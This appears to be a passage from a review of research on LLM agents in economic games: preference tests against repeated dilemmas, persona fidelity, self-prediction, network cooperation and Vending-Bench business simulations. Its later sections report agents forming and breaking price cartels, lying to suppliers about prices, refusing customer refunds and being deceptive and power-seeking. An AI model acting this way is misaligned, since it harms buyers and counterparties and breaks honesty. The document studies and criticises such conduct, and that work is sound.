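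The weights m, q and v add up to 1 if the sign of q is ignored. A negative q means the agent likes unequal payoffs. The share a is 0 for an agent that cares only about its own money and 1 for one that cares only about its partner's. The players' choices also raise or lower a separate score for the environment, which never adds to their money.

The second set allows for five departures from perfect play:

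- looking only at the current round
- giving later rounds less weight
- repeating or avoiding the previous action
- sometimes choosing an option that scores slightly worse than the best one
- lapsing, which means choosing completely at random

Suppose that each token an agent contributes to a public good returns 0.5 to the agent and 0.8 to its partner, and that the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. A selfish agent that plans ahead will contribute, because a net loss of 0.5 now brings in 0.8 next round. A selfish agent that considers only the current round will keep everything. An agent that places more than about 38% of its weight on its partner's payoff, and the rest on its own, will contribute whether or not it plans ahead. A researcher who ignored planning could therefore mistake foresight for kindness, or short-sightedness for greed. The final round helps to distinguish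 the kind agent from the selfish one that plans ahead, since only the kind agent still contributes.

Abels and colleagues look for the combinations of values and errors that make the agent's choices most likely. Different combinations can sometimes fit the same choices, so this doesn't perfectly separate values from errors.

### Do preference tests predict play in a dilemma?

Abels and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three two-player dilemmas: a public goods game, a game in which players risked losing money if their combined contributions were too low, and a game in which they drew on a shared stock that could collapse. The models played each game for one to five rounds against a program whose rule appeared in the prompt. Each game had 500 random scenarios with different payoffs, lengths and starting wealth.

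The models also took 15 preference tests, ten of which researchers had already used with people. These asked for single decisions, such as dividing a budget or giving up tokens to retire EU emission permits.

Without a persona, all three models looked generous in the tests, giving about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's, and a high weight to the environment. But in all three dilemmas, *a* was close to zero and the weight on the environment was much lower. The weight on the payoff gap was near zero in both settings, which fits the finding by Horton and colleagues that a preference for equality is needed to explain few choices when the total payoff can change.

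In the final round of every dilemma, every model earned more for itself than its test answers predicted. There were no later rounds to plan for, so a failure to plan doesn't fully explain the gap between tests and games. Muse and Qwen showed this most clearly in the public goods game, where their partners ended up with little. The agents may have given less weight to their partner's payoff because they knew the partner was following a fixed rule.

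Instructions narrowed the gap. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, ranging from purely self-interested to concerned only with the environment, 23 of which had specific target weights. The table compares some of these targets with the average weights inferred from the models' choices.

| Weight | Target | Inferred from dilemmas | Inferred from tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's share (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
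| Partner's share (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Equality (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Money (m) | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

The agents followed extreme instructions well, but in the dilemmas they hardly distinguished a weight of one third on money from a weight of one half. How well they followed instructions also depended on the game. Personas meant to care only about the environment had an inferred environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 when they shared a stock. A user who tells an agent to put the environment first could therefore get quite different behaviour in different situations.

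### Does play in one dilemma predict play in another?

Abels and colleagues next used the values and errors they had estimated in one dilemma, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared these predictions with those of a nearly perfect planner with exactly the values in the persona's instructions. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model, source game and target game, the transferred estimates predicted the agent's actual choice at least as often as the planner did. In the other three, they did only slightly worse.

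The collective-risk dilemma was the most useful game for predicting behaviour in the other two, possibly because it shares features with both. Predictions from the shared-stock game to the public goods game were the weakest, and they were less accurate than the planner's for the resulting payoffs and environmental scores.

This is evidence, though limited, that play carries over from one game to another. A planner that almost never errs is an easy benchmark to beat, because it assigns almost no probability to what an imperfect agent does. The agents also had the same persona in both games, so some of the similarity comes from reading the same instructions twice. The instructions can't explain all of it, because the inferred weights on equality usually matched those from another game more closely than they matched the instructions, so the agents seem to have departed from their instructions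 in similar ways across games. All three dilemmas were short and used tokens and a scripted partner, so success here doesn't guarantee success in an open-ended negotiation.

### Do agents do what they say they will do?

A cheaper way to predict an agent's behaviour is to ask it. Mannekote and colleagues tried this with three models from 2024 in the trust game. They first asked each model how attributes such as age, education and openness affect trust. The model then played the sender as 50 different personas, and the researchers compared the order it had predicted with the order of the amounts sent. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders match, and 0 means that they are unrelated. These are the medians over nine attributes:

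| What the researchers asked | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which groups are more trusting? | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| The same, after explaining the game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| How many dollars would each group send? | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Explaining the game didn't improve the predictions. When the models predicted dollar amounts, they also exaggerated how much personality matters, overstating the share of the variation due to openness by about 55 percentage points.

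Some of the mismatch may be noise. With only 50 personas, if an attribute makes little difference, the order of its groups is largely due to chance. Citizenship has only two groups, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

Putting a model's own predictions into its prompt raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to zero for Gemma. When Mannekote and colleagues slightly altered the predictions before adding them, none of the models followed them well, with correlations of 0.30, −0.14 and 0.08. A researcher who writes into the prompt that older people are more generous therefore can't assume that the simulated older people will be.

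The models also forecast their own transfers up to six rounds ahead, against a receiver that always returned $1, $3 or $5 if it had enough. Their errors mostly grew with the number of rounds, even though the receiver was predictable. OLMo showed a similar gap between belief and action in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, where it forecast a profit from trusting a stranger but sent little.

### Can a group match people when its members don't?

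Simulated groups might still be useful if individual mistakes cancel out. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* by using LLM agents to repeat a large prisoner's dilemma experiment that Gracia Lázaro and others had run with people. Each player made one choice per round and played it against all its neighbours in a network. The regular network had 625 players with four neighbours each, and the uneven one had 604 players with between 2 and 16. A control version reshuffled the neighbours every round.

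Nine open models produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers used the one closest to the human average, a version of Llama 4, for the remaining comparisons. The table shows the average cooperation rate, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, fixed neighbours | 37% (17) | 29% (7) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 41% (16) | 31% (15) |
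| Regular, reshuffled | 29% (21) | 24% (5) |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32% (21) | 36% (9) |

The agents' cooperation fell early and then levelled off, much as people's did. But the averages are only roughly similar, and the researchers had chosen this model because it came closest to people's behaviour, which makes even the group-level match less impressive.

The agents matched individual people less well. Some people cooperated often and others hardly at all, while most of the agents behaved alike. In at least two of the four versions, players who cooperated at random, at the average human rate, would have reproduced the differences between people better than the agents did. The comparison slightly favours the random players, since they start with the correct average.

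The agents also reacted to their neighbours differently from people. A person who had just cooperated was more likely to do so again if more neighbours had cooperated. In the regular network, the cooperation rates of agents who had just cooperated differed from the human rates by about 40 percentage points. Adding noise by replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the gap only to about 26 points.

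These differences matter when researchers use agents to predict the effect of an institution. A group in which everyone cooperates 40% of the time has the same average cooperation rate as one in which 40% of the members always cooperate and the rest never do. A reputation system that helps players avoid defectors could help the second group a lot, but it wouldn't help the first, because everyone's record there is about the same.

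Inferring in the other direction, from single agents to groups, is just as risky. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which groups of agents developed strong shared biases although the individuals had none. Chen's experiments on group favouritism show a related risk. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly when playing with copies of itself that did the same, but copied favouritism when it saw a record of it.

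### Do agents simply recognise famous games?

Language models are trained on many textbooks and research papers that describe the rules and results of these games. An agent might therefore repeat a well-known answer in a game but behave quite differently in a situation it doesn't recognise.

There is some evidence for this. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Phi 4 treated rejection as a risk, although it would not have reduced the model's payoff. This suggests that Phi 4 recognised the ultimatum game but missed the change in the rules. The currency-trading version is weaker evidence, because the new story also made a gift less appropriate.

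Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to keep models from recognising the game by calling its two choices GREEN and BROWN. They didn't run the same game with the ordinary names, so their experiment can't show whether the new names changed anything. A capable model could also recognise the game from its payoffs. The random scenarios used by Abels and colleagues are harder to answer from memory, since no paper lists the right contribution for each one. Memory could therefore explain part of the gap between generous choices in the tests and selfish choices in the games. However, five of the 15 tests were new, and the researchers didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar tests to check this.

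Recognising a game also doesn't determine how an agent plays it. The models in Horton and colleagues' experiment had almost certainly been trained on the original results, yet they didn't choose as the original participants did. People bring habits and norms from elsewhere into the laboratory too. If an agent applies what it learned from texts about bargaining whenever it bargains, the influence of those texts is part of the behaviour a researcher needs to predict.

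Memorised results are a major flaw in a study that uses agents to discover how people behave, because the agents may only be repeating published findings. If the aim is instead to predict the behaviour of the agents themselves, the danger is that the real task looks different from the game. A good test would change the story without changing the payoffs, then keep the same story and change the payoffs so that the textbook answer became a bad one. Dong and colleagues did the first part and found that a model's choices under some wordings often predicted its choices under another poorly.

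### What happens when agents run competing shops?

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, tests agents in a setting much closer to ordinary business. A model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. It starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

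Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The business site Inc. Russia describes games from the summer of 2026 in which Claude competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell drinks, which cost $1.50 to buy, for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately charged $2.14. Claude's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it also cut its price to $2.14. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the management and asked for its rival to be punished.

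Across all the games, Claude broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude had noted at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Ignorance of the law therefore doesn't explain its behaviour.

These results differ greatly from Affonso's, in which Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated more than any other model. Opus 5 is a later model, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 itself was deceptive and sought power in Vending-Bench. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Affonso's prompts gave no goal, whereas the arena's goal was to make more money than the other models. An agent with that goal gains nothing from raising everyone's profits equally, but it can get ahead by making a deal and breaking it.

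Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded. All three still deceived suppliers. In one case, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price.

The arena offers detailed examples but only a few games per model. The agents knew that they were in a simulation, and the management never acted on complaints, so an agent that broke a deal faced no consequences except those its rivals could impose. Inc. Russia reports that the researchers consider the evidence too anecdotal to rank the models confidently. The market also had only three sellers, and Lee and colleagues argue that setups this small can't show effects that appear only in large populations.

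### When does cooperation between sellers harm buyers?

A price agreement is a form of cooperation. Suppose two sellers buy drinks for $1.50 each, and together they sell 100 drinks if both charge $2.15 or 130 if both charge $1.60. Each seller earns $32.50 at the higher price and $6.50 at the lower one. But a seller who charges $2.14 while the other charges $2.15 takes all the customers and earns about $64. The sellers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping the price high counts as cooperating.

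The buyers aren't players in that dilemma, so a score that counted only the sellers would leave out the buyers' losses. At the higher price, 100 buyers pay 55 cents more each, or $55 in total. Another 30 go without a drink, a loss of about $8 if the most they would pay is spread evenly between the two prices. The buyers therefore lose about $63 while the sellers gain $52, which leaves everyone together about $11 worse off.

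The same model can look admirable in one study and worrying in another. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Anthropic's Fable almost always chose the action that helped its group. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion. Andon Labs also reports that the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. A readiness to work with other agents could produce both results, though pursuing profit explains the cartels just as well.

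Sellers don't need to agree with each other for prices to rise. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. The Gemini agents in Yao and colleagues' Cournot game also raised their profits without communicating.

Breaking a cartel can benefit buyers, even when the seller who breaks it lied to its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol's customers saved only a cent per drink, but a longer price war could have saved them much more. The number of broken agreements therefore measures honesty between sellers but is a poor measure of how well the agents treat everyone else. Likewise, a score based on the sellers' profits would count Opus 5.5's refusals to collude as failures to cooperate, and would miss the refunds that Opus 5.5 refused to give its customers.
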